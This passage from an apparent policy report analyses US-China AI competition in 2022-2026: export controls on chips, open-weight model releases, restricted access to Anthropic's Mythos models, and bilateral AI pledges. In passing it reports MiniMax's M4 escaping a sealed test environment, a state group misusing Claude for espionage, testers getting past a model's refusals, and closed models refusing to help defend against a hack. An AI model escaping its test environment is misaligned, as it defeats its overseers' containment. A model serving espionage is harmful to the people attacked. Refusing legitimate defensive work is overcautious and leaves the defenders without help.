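Rivals might learn more from an openly military programme than from informal ties with private firms. A military programme has its own budget, a chain of command and senior officers whom foreign counterparts can question. The present arrangement is much harder to follow. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of how closely the military works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Legislators can also hold a general responsible for a programme more easily than they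 can a company that provides a model and cannot see how anyone uses it. The proposal for an AI cartel in the collection by Kreps and colleagues likewise assumes that rivals are safer when they can recognise military AI.

Armed forces are good at keeping secrets, and a journalist who sued for records of a special access programme would probably get nothing. Putting frontier AI under military command would also look like the state drive for strategic advantage that rivals fear, and it would remove many of the customers, shareholders and private lawsuits that now make information public. The Atomic Energy Commission was extremely secretive even though it was civilian, so visibility seems to depend more on what a government publishes than on whether officers or civilians are in charge.

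A government could get some of the benefits of both civilian and military control by leaving development to civilians and declaring the military's part in it. It would name the military units that use frontier models, publish what they spend and keep their chips in separate buildings. Rivals could then watch those buildings for growth, but they still could not rule out that the military was also secretly using the civilian data centres.

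## Export controls: a security measure or a bid for permanent superiority?

Private companies build most American AI, but the federal government decides which chips American firms may sell abroad. Its export controls are therefore some of the best evidence Beijing has of what Washington itself wants. They are hard to interpret, because a government would want to keep the best chips out of China whether it feared China's army or sought dominance.

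### What the controls restrict

The public learned on 1 September 2022 that the US government had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their fastest AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. A much broader rule in October covered the chips and the machines for making them. It also barred American citizens and green card holders from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, as Ambrose (2022) reported. The rule applied to chips made in other countries too, because nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment or software.

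The 2022 rule applied to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia continued selling similar chips to China with slower data exchange. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange condition, so speed alone could bring a chip under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed but plenty of fast memory, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024 the government added more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies to its lists.

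In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have faced few limits, while most other countries could have bought roughly 50,000 chips each through 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It repealed most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

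U.S. policy on Nvidia's sales to China has changed direction several times. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak speed, if the government received 25 percent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

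A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, by contrast, tightened the controls. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Running at 30 percent of their peak speed, that many chips would take about 35 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

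### What Washington says the controls are for

The Commerce Department justified the October 2022 rule by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States used to think it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but that in advanced logic and memory chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as ...". CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) called this a major change in strategy. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, the trade lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech a "transformational document".

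The November 2026 rule states a third aim, which is to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to "train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). "SI" is again Trump's "Super Intelligence", and Beijing could take it literally as a plan to keep superintelligence from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is milder and mentions only the need to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

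| Stated aim | When | What China could buy if this were the only aim |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from military uses | October 2022 rule, and earlier policy | Anything that stayed in civilian hands |
| Stay a couple of generations ahead | Before September 2022 | Good chips, a few years late |
| Keep "as large of a lead as possible" | Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | As little as Washington could arrange |
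| Stop Chinese companies from training advanced models | November 2026 rule | Chips for running models and training small ones |

Only Sullivan's aim, the largest possible lead, has no limit. China could tolerate a rival that wanted to stay two generations ahead, since the gap would not grow. But a government with Sullivan's aim will try to widen its lead however far behind China already is, and a large enough lead would be a DSA. In the same speech, Sullivan praised the restrictions on Russia for imposing costs on an adversary and suggested that such controls could degrade its forces over time. Anyone in Beijing who thinks Washington wants lasting superiority can cite the speech as evidence.

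The speech is weaker evidence of a bid for permanent superiority than it may look. Sullivan was talking about chips, not about dictating terms to the world, and he justified the policy by saying that America faced a competitor "determined to overtake" its technological leadership, as a frightened government might. Later policy has also not followed the principle consistently, since a government that wanted the largest possible lead would not have approved exports of the H200.

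### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the controls

Chinese officials mostly accuse Washington of economic bullying. The day after the November 2026 rule appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United States was stretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's complaint that the rule departed from what the two heads of state had agreed. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for a return to consultation. Xi Jinping used stronger language in March 2023, when he accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment,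 encirclement and suppression", though he was not speaking only about chips.

In these statements, Chinese officials do not accuse the United States of seeking a DSA through AI. Beijing may worry mainly about growth and trade, or officials may keep their military fears out of press briefings. The difference matters for reassurance, because better terms of trade might satisfy a government that mainly feels cheated of economic development, while one that feared subjugation would want to know what Washington intended to do with its lead.

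Beijing also has to guess why each rule appeared when it did. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November rule as a response to a domestic scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that the rule came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump. A Chinese official could just as easily see it as pressure ahead of the talks.

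### How China has responded

China has spent heavily on making its own chips, but it began long before the controls. Its national chip fund started in 2014 and raised a second round in 2019. The third round, the $47.5 billion that Werner describes, came in 2024 and was about as large as the first two together. The American controls probably made this effort more urgent, and they gave it a guaranteed market. According to CSIS, critics argue that Chinese chip designers had been unable to win customers from Nvidia, and that the controls would give them those customers and the revenue to improve.

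Beijing has also restricted exports of materials that other countries need. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* records that it added graphite that October. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* recounts that China announced new controls on rare earths and other goods ten days later. A Chinese spokesman presented them partly as a response to the American move, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

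For the first time, those rules required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain goods between two countries outside China, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. Beijing had adopted the kind of "long-arm jurisdiction" that it condemns in American rules. The two governments suspended both sets of measures for a year as part of a trade truce.

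On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology in large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents meant for defence or critical infrastructure. It would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The draft also covers some designs for AI and memory chips.

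The exceptions are wide. Technology already public through open-source release or scientific papers is exempt, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models over the internet, because the draft covers only the deployment of restricted models abroad (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

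The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", and that the draft did not target any country. Cui Fan, the trade scholar who wrote about the 2025 dispute, gave Global Times a reason that had more to do with competition. Cui said some countries were restricting China's research while pressing it to hand over technology, and controls would stop them from "cherry-picking" its most advanced work.

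### How Washington reads China's controls

American officials describe China's controls much as Chinese officials describe America's. In October 2025 Trump accused Beijing of trying to hold the world "captive", and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the rare-earth rules a "global supply-chain power grab". Neither accepted China's explanation that it was protecting its security and responding to an American measure.

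Washington has less to fear from the 2026 draft, because American developers don't depend on Chinese models the way carmakers depend on Chinese magnets. But China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the United States might retaliate. Dodge and Hochberg had already argued that Beijing uses every tool of the state to give its own companies an advantage in technological competition, and readers who agree with them will see the draft as further evidence.

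An executive at a Chinese solar company told Global Times that, under the draft, China would share mature technologies and protect advanced ones. This is close to the American approach that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, and it suggests that the leader in a technology tends to protect its lead whatever its wider aims. China also introduced controls on battery manufacturing in 2025, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in that field.

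### Would a restrained government impose the same controls?

Restricting chip exports is evidence that a government is aggressive only if a restrained government would have been less likely to do it. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that the American government is aggressive, and thinks an aggressive government would restrict AI chip exports 95 percent of the time and a restrained one 80 percent of the time. If Washington then restricts them, Beijing's estimate should rise only to about 34 percent.

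The 80 percent figure is plausible because a ban on military sales alone would not keep chips from the Chinese military. A civilian buyer could pass them on or let the military use its computers. A restrained government that feared a Chinese DSA would also want a comfortable lead, and might not know how large a lead was safe.

Beijing could learn more from details that a purely defensive government would handle differently from one seeking permanent superiority. A defensive government might name conditions for lifting the controls, such as inspections of Chinese data centres or a mutual cap on compute, while one seeking permanent superiority would have none to offer. The American rules offer China no such conditions. This is only weak evidence that Washington wants permanent superiority, because governments rarely include terms for ending their export controls.

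The breadth of the controls is harder to judge. A threshold of 760 H100s catches many ordinary business customers, and Morrison Foerster describes the long-term American goal as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, whether military or civilian. But a low threshold also makes it harder for a customer to get around the controls by renting a little computing power in each of many places. The diffusion rule, which the United States never enforced, would have limited chips even for countries that threaten nobody. That is consistent with wanting to dominate everyone, but also with wanting to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, as some already had.

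The most informative evidence may be what a government does with its lead. If export controls are meant to gain time for safety, the government should slow its own frontier AI development, at least a little. A government seeking permanent superiority would hold its rival back while developing its own AI at full speed.

### Buying time or raising the alarm

The case for using export controls to gain time starts from the American lead in compute. That lead is seven to one, or about two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. With that margin, American developers could slow down for safety work, as Amodei wants, without falling behind. If the two countries were level, neither would risk slowing down first.

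So far the United States has used little of its two-year margin for caution. Anthropic waited 14 days and OpenAI paused for eleven, and the government required neither. Dodge and Hochberg, who support strict controls, also want the United States to go "as quickly as possible". They cite estimates that chokepoints such as chip controls lose half their effectiveness in five to ten years. This limits how long chip controls alone could keep any state superior, but it would not reassure a rival that expected a DSA within three years.

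Preventing misuse is a separate argument for export controls. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure, in November 2025, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, succeeding against about four. Chip controls would not have prevented this, because the group was using an American company's model. Limits on who can use the models address such misuse more directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction. Chip controls are better suited to keeping a hostile state from building and running such models on its own.

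Critics argue that the controls are making an enemy of China. The Cairo Review says that aiming them at China has blocked agreement on AI safety and encouraged closed development, so each side finds it harder to tell how close the other is to AGI. It also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were approaching AGI with chips made in Taiwan, China might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. The controls make such action a little more likely because they reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped.

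There is strong evidence that the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, but only weak evidence that they speed up its pursuit of superintelligence. Beijing has invested heavily in Huawei and its suppliers, but its published plans still emphasise spreading AI through the economy. China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, which suggests that the controls have probably also held it back, although DeepSeek built excellent models despite them. Whether the controls make a preventive attack more likely depends on how Beijing interprets the American lead they protect, and the United States has done little to explain that lead.

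### Easing the controls as a signal

Relaxing the controls would be unusually easy for China to observe, since Chinese companies would receive the chips. It would also set back an aggressive American government more than a restrained one, because a government counting on a DSA would be giving up part of the lead in compute it needed. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so selling China a million H200s would cut the American lead from about seven to one to under five to one.

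An honest government would also take a risk by letting China buy the chips, because this would raise the chance that China gained a DSA. It would also speed up AI development in China, which is bad for everyone if the race itself is dangerous.

Washington can quickly reverse licences for future sales. It banned H20 sales and then allowed them again within about three months. It could hardly take back chips already delivered, though it could cut off spare parts and software support. But delivered chips lose value as a signal as the American stock of AI chips grows. A million H200s equal about 7 percent of that stock today, and would equal about 1 percent in two years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Washington would therefore have to keep selling chips to keep reassuring Beijing.

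The larger problem is that the United States might sell chips for reasons unrelated to restraint. Suppose Beijing starts with the 34 percent estimate above and thinks a restrained government would approve H200 sales 40 percent of the time and an aggressive one 15 percent of the time. An approval should then lower its estimate to about 16 percent. But if Beijing thinks an aggressive government would approve the sales 30 percent of the time, because it wanted the money or wanted to keep China dependent, the estimate should fall only to about 28 percent.

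American officials have encouraged the less flattering explanations. The government demanded a share of the revenue, as a business partner would. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and that China was not getting even America's third-best chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that month over possible security risks in the H20 and then discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing could also see easing as a trade for rare-earth magnets. When Washington suspended its ownership rule in 2025, China suspended its rare-earth controls in return.

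A standing rule would be clearer than a series of deals. The United States could return to its older approach and promise that China may always buy chips two generations behind the best, without asking for payment or anything else in return. This would restore the limit on Washington's intended lead that Sullivan's phrase removed. Congress would have to write the promise into law for it to outlast one administration, which looks unlikely while legislators are pressing for tighter controls.

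The United States could instead sell better chips only to Chinese data centres that report how they use them. Each sale would reduce the American lead without adding to the number of chips whose location is unknown. China might refuse, since its regulators were worried about hidden features in the H20. It would have less reason to be suspicious if American data centres sent Beijing the same reports.

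## Open-weight release: giving up a monopoly

Publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) gives a rival a finished model, whereas selling the rival chips lets it train its own. A state that wanted a monopoly on powerful AI would presumably stop its companies from publishing weights, so open-weight release looks like evidence that the state doesn't want one.

A foreign government can check an open-weight release without inspectors by downloading the files and testing the model on its own computers. A release is also permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that anyone can copy the files, pass them on and run them where the developer cannot see. But the government cannot tell from the download whether the developer has a better model that it has not released.

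### What the developer keeps

A developer that publishes a model keeps its chips, its training data, some of its methods and any successor it is already training. The chips probably matter most. With seven times China's compute, American laboratories could run seven copies of a shared model for every Chinese one. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of American compute, which would make the ratio twenty to one. If automated AI research is the likeliest route to a DSA, the leading state could publish its best model and still be well placed to pull ahead again.

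Training data and methods can also be very valuable. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but Epoch estimates that it took about 1 percent as much computing to train. A rival that downloads Kimi K2.5 gets the model, but not the training data or all of Moonshot's knowledge of how to train such a model with so little computing.

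### Chinese releases since R1

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, changed how other Chinese companies thought about openness. Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said R1 showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from related services. He added that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai had to release its models openly to reach them. Yicai Global's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* reports that Chinese models have since overtaken American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with 41 percent of downloads.

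Some leading companies have held back their best systems. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba published its smaller Qwen models but sold access to the strongest, and in April 2026 both Alibaba and Z.ai launched new closed models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the shift to the companies' need for money. This shift did not last. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at hacking when AISI tested it that summer, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and in August Alibaba released the weights of its top model, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes.

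More recently, companies have begun to limit open releases for safety reasons. On 3 December DeepSeek published rules under which it will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It can release a model weaker than the best open one under standard procedures. If a model matches or beats the best open one in some area, DeepSeek will analyse the danger, test the model without the filters that protect its online service, and seek approval from an internal ethics committee. If the model matches the best closed ones, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

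The strictest rule will therefore apply only once DeepSeek catches up with the frontier, which is when a release would be the best evidence that China did not want a monopoly. DeepSeek has good safety reasons for the rule, but a rival could not easily tell whether DeepSeek had withheld a particular model for those reasons. The committee's members come from the company's own departments (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*), and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*).

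MiniMax found that its M4 model could break published encryption schemes and escape from a sealed test environment. It restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them only to a limited set of research institutions in China, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. A foreign government that downloads M4 can verify what the public version does, but not the abilities offered to those institutions.

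### American support for open models

The US government also favours openness. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encouraged open models but left developers to decide what to release. It argued that such models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value". That argument treats openness as a way to compete, so it would do little to reassure Beijing.

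American companies have mostly published the weights of models well short of their best. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and, two days later, launched GPT-5, a closed model that scores nine points higher on Epoch's index. Meta, long the main American advocate of open models, kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026.

### The gap between open and closed models

How much a release helps a rival depends on how far the published model trails the best closed models. The table draws on AISI's tests and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

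| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests. Epoch's October estimate uses a different index, so comparing it with AISI's does not show whether the gap has since widened. The true gap may also be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap measured at four months could be nearer eight.

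Since the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, a Chinese release gives American laboratories little that they did not have months earlier. An engineer at Z.ai made a similar point to Cheung and Wang, saying that most people lack the computers to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and that the United States has the computers but already has stronger models. An American release of the best closed model would help Chinese developers much more, because it would save them several months of catching up.

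### Shared good, market strategy or follower's choice?

Beijing presents open models as a shared good. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, and 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization to narrow what Chinese officials call the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. China's open models have already benefited some users abroad. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council about a hacking attack on the company. Closed American models refused to help with the defence because of their safeguards, so staff used an open Chinese model.

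Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted* (2026) suggests that treating civilian AI as a global public good could weaken talk of an arms race. It might, but the article also expects both countries to continue their national security programmes, which are what each side fears most.

There is equally good evidence that openness is a way to win markets and set standards. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries which adopt China's open models will naturally also accept its technical standards, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to published models, which helps them compete with Nvidia. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, describes a cycle in which widespread use of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more users. Mazarr reports that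 Chinese experts expect open models to bring long-term advantages in "capturing global AI network power". Such influence could be valuable to China, but it is far from a DSA, because a country that has downloaded the weights can keep using them after a quarrel with Beijing.

The least flattering interpretation is that China shares its models because it is behind and will stop once it leads. Cheung and Wang describe openness as a deliberate response to China's shortage of compute, since developers around the world improve the models without using Chinese chips. Publishing models also hurts the leader. The Taipei Times (2026) wrote that free models weakened the "moat" American companies were trying to build with their enormous spending. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court that core technology affecting national security should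 in principle stay closed.

But being behind only partly explains the companies' choices. Z.ai was behind in 2024 and kept its flagship model closed, and ByteDance still keeps its flagship closed. Alibaba went from closed to open in August with a model that ranked second in the world on one test of visual ability. The need for customers and revenue explains these choices better than any national plan does. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government's position is still unsettled. Xi called for openness in the Shanghai speech but also for security and control. Beijing could stop the releases if it came to see them as too dangerous, and nobody can test what China would do with a lead until it has one.

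### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. It instead gave the model to selected organisations, mostly in IT and finance, to find and fix weaknesses in software under a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI's tests support the concern. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing.

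This can look like hoarding to a rival. American companies had a powerful hacking tool that foreign governments could not examine, and it could be used to exploit weaknesses as well as to fix them. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that concern about models like Mythos strengthened Beijing's efforts to protect its own. Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the companies' most advanced systems. American restrictions thus seem to have encouraged Chinese ones, although the draft export controls that followed in October exempted open-source releases.

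Friendly governments were also uneasy. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the European Union's AI Office met regularly with Anthropic but had no access to Mythos Preview, even though the office's job is to oversee such models.

The US government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. DW reports that Washington cited possible misuse by Chinese military intelligence. A European Commission spokesperson responded that such measures should not discriminate against international partners. The order was short-lived, but it showed that foreign customers of an American model could lose access overnight. Chinese scholars quoted by Cheung and Wang cite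 this risk as a reason to want models whose weights they hold themselves.

Restricting a dangerous model is still poor evidence of a bid for dominance, since a government that isn't seeking dominance would also want to keep a hacking tool from criminals. The choice of who gets access is more informative. A programme that included hospitals and power companies in rival countries would fit the stated aim of defence, while one limited by nationality fits either defence or advantage. Glasswing may have reassured rivals slightly, because when a company with access, such as Cisco, repairs its products, customers everywhere can install the repair, which leaves American hackers one fewer weakness to use.

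### Could staged access reassure at lower risk?

The main objection to open weights is that they give dangerous abilities to everyone, including terrorists and criminals. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that people who hold the weights can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again. Epoch found that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

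This danger also makes release less reassuring. *Red Lines* calls Chinese AI a growing threat to American security, partly because Chinese developers publish capable models. A state could therefore convince its rival that it did not want a monopoly and still alarm that rival.

Supporters of openness reply that states could share access in stages. A state could publish every model after a fixed delay, so that software makers have time to prepare. Models published a year late would give China nothing today, because its own models are only a few months behind. They would matter if automated research widened the American lead, but then a year might be far too long a delay. If research ran at ten times its old pace, the newest unpublished models would be ahead of the published ones by what used to be ten years of progress. A better rule would limit how far a state's newest model could outperform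 its best published one, and shorten the delay as progress sped up. Rivals would still have to trust the state about models it had not announced.

Another option is to let foreign scientists or companies use a model through a monitored service without giving them the weights. The developer can then block dangerous requests and cut off anyone who misuses the model. This is safer than publishing the weights and is enough to share medical or defensive benefits, but it reassures a rival much less. The developer might see what the rival was asking, and a government can end such access quickly, as the order of June 2026 showed.

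### Permanent releases and changeable policies

Rivals can fully observe a release, but they can see very little of the models a state keeps private. How well a release distinguishes aggressive states from restrained ones depends on whether the state is ahead. A state that is behind gives up little by publishing and gains users, influence and outside help, so it would gladly publish even if it were aggressive. An aggressive leader that published would lose some of the advantage it was counting on. But a restrained leader may also refuse to publish for fear of misuse, so rivals should not infer much from a leader's refusal.

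A developer can't take back a model it has released, but it can stop releasing new ones at any time. Alibaba's changes of course show how easily a company can switch, and Beijing or Washington could order all its companies to stop. The weights already published would remain available, but they would soon fall behind the frontier. A rival relying on them might not notice the change of policy at once, because gaps of several months between major releases are normal.

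## What Washington and Beijing have pledged to each other

The United States and China have made each other a few promises about AI. These should be harder to abandon than a company's decision to publish a model, which the company can reverse on its own. The two governments have agreed to discuss AI's risks, set up a channel for reporting accidents and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. No agreement between them limits the pace of AI development, the growth of compute or the automation of AI research.

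### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without an agreement. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

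Neither leader gave up much by making this promise, since an aggressive leader would want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons as much as a restrained one would. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check that the promise is being kept. The promise also leaves open the route to a DSA, because a president could have AI plan a disarming strike and then order it in person. It is more useful against accidents, such as a faulty system launching missiles.

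The two governments then went more than two years without another round of formal talks, as Xiao Qian (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Neither government broke an agreement by letting the talks lapse.

### Three summits in 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman said they had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. Both governments called their relationship one of "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and concluded that the two sides meant different things by the term.

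The firmest pledges came from the Washington summit in September. The table compares the American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026), with the Chinese text, from the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
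| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese text also includes a pledge that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

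The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so Washington would need another term to promise not to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, came closest to promising not to seek a DSA. The two leaders had agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Wang explained that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang was talking about relations in general, and neither government's text includes the phrase. China also gives up little by renouncing such an advantage, because it has a tenth of the world's AI compute and is unlikely to gain one soon. The same words from Trump would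 be more informative, since they would contradict the June memorandum's promise of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage".

### What Shenzhen produced

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

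Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first rule would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second would let AI choose every target once a person had approved the operation.

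China's account does not make clear which rule Xi accepted, if either. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety and keep AI "under human control", but it does not mention a military agreement, a session of the dialogue that both governments had scheduled for November, or an opening date for the incident channel.

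As of early December, the two governments have a named dialogue, a channel with no published procedures and a military understanding that only the American side has described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The trade negotiators now also handle most of the AI talks, according to a commentary from Fudan University, whereas diplomats and science officials shaped the first round in 2024. Trade negotiators meet often, which helps keep the AI talks alive. But if the truce collapsed, the AI talks could end too, and any restraint they produced might look like a concession made in exchange for tariff cuts.

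### The limits officials have ruled out

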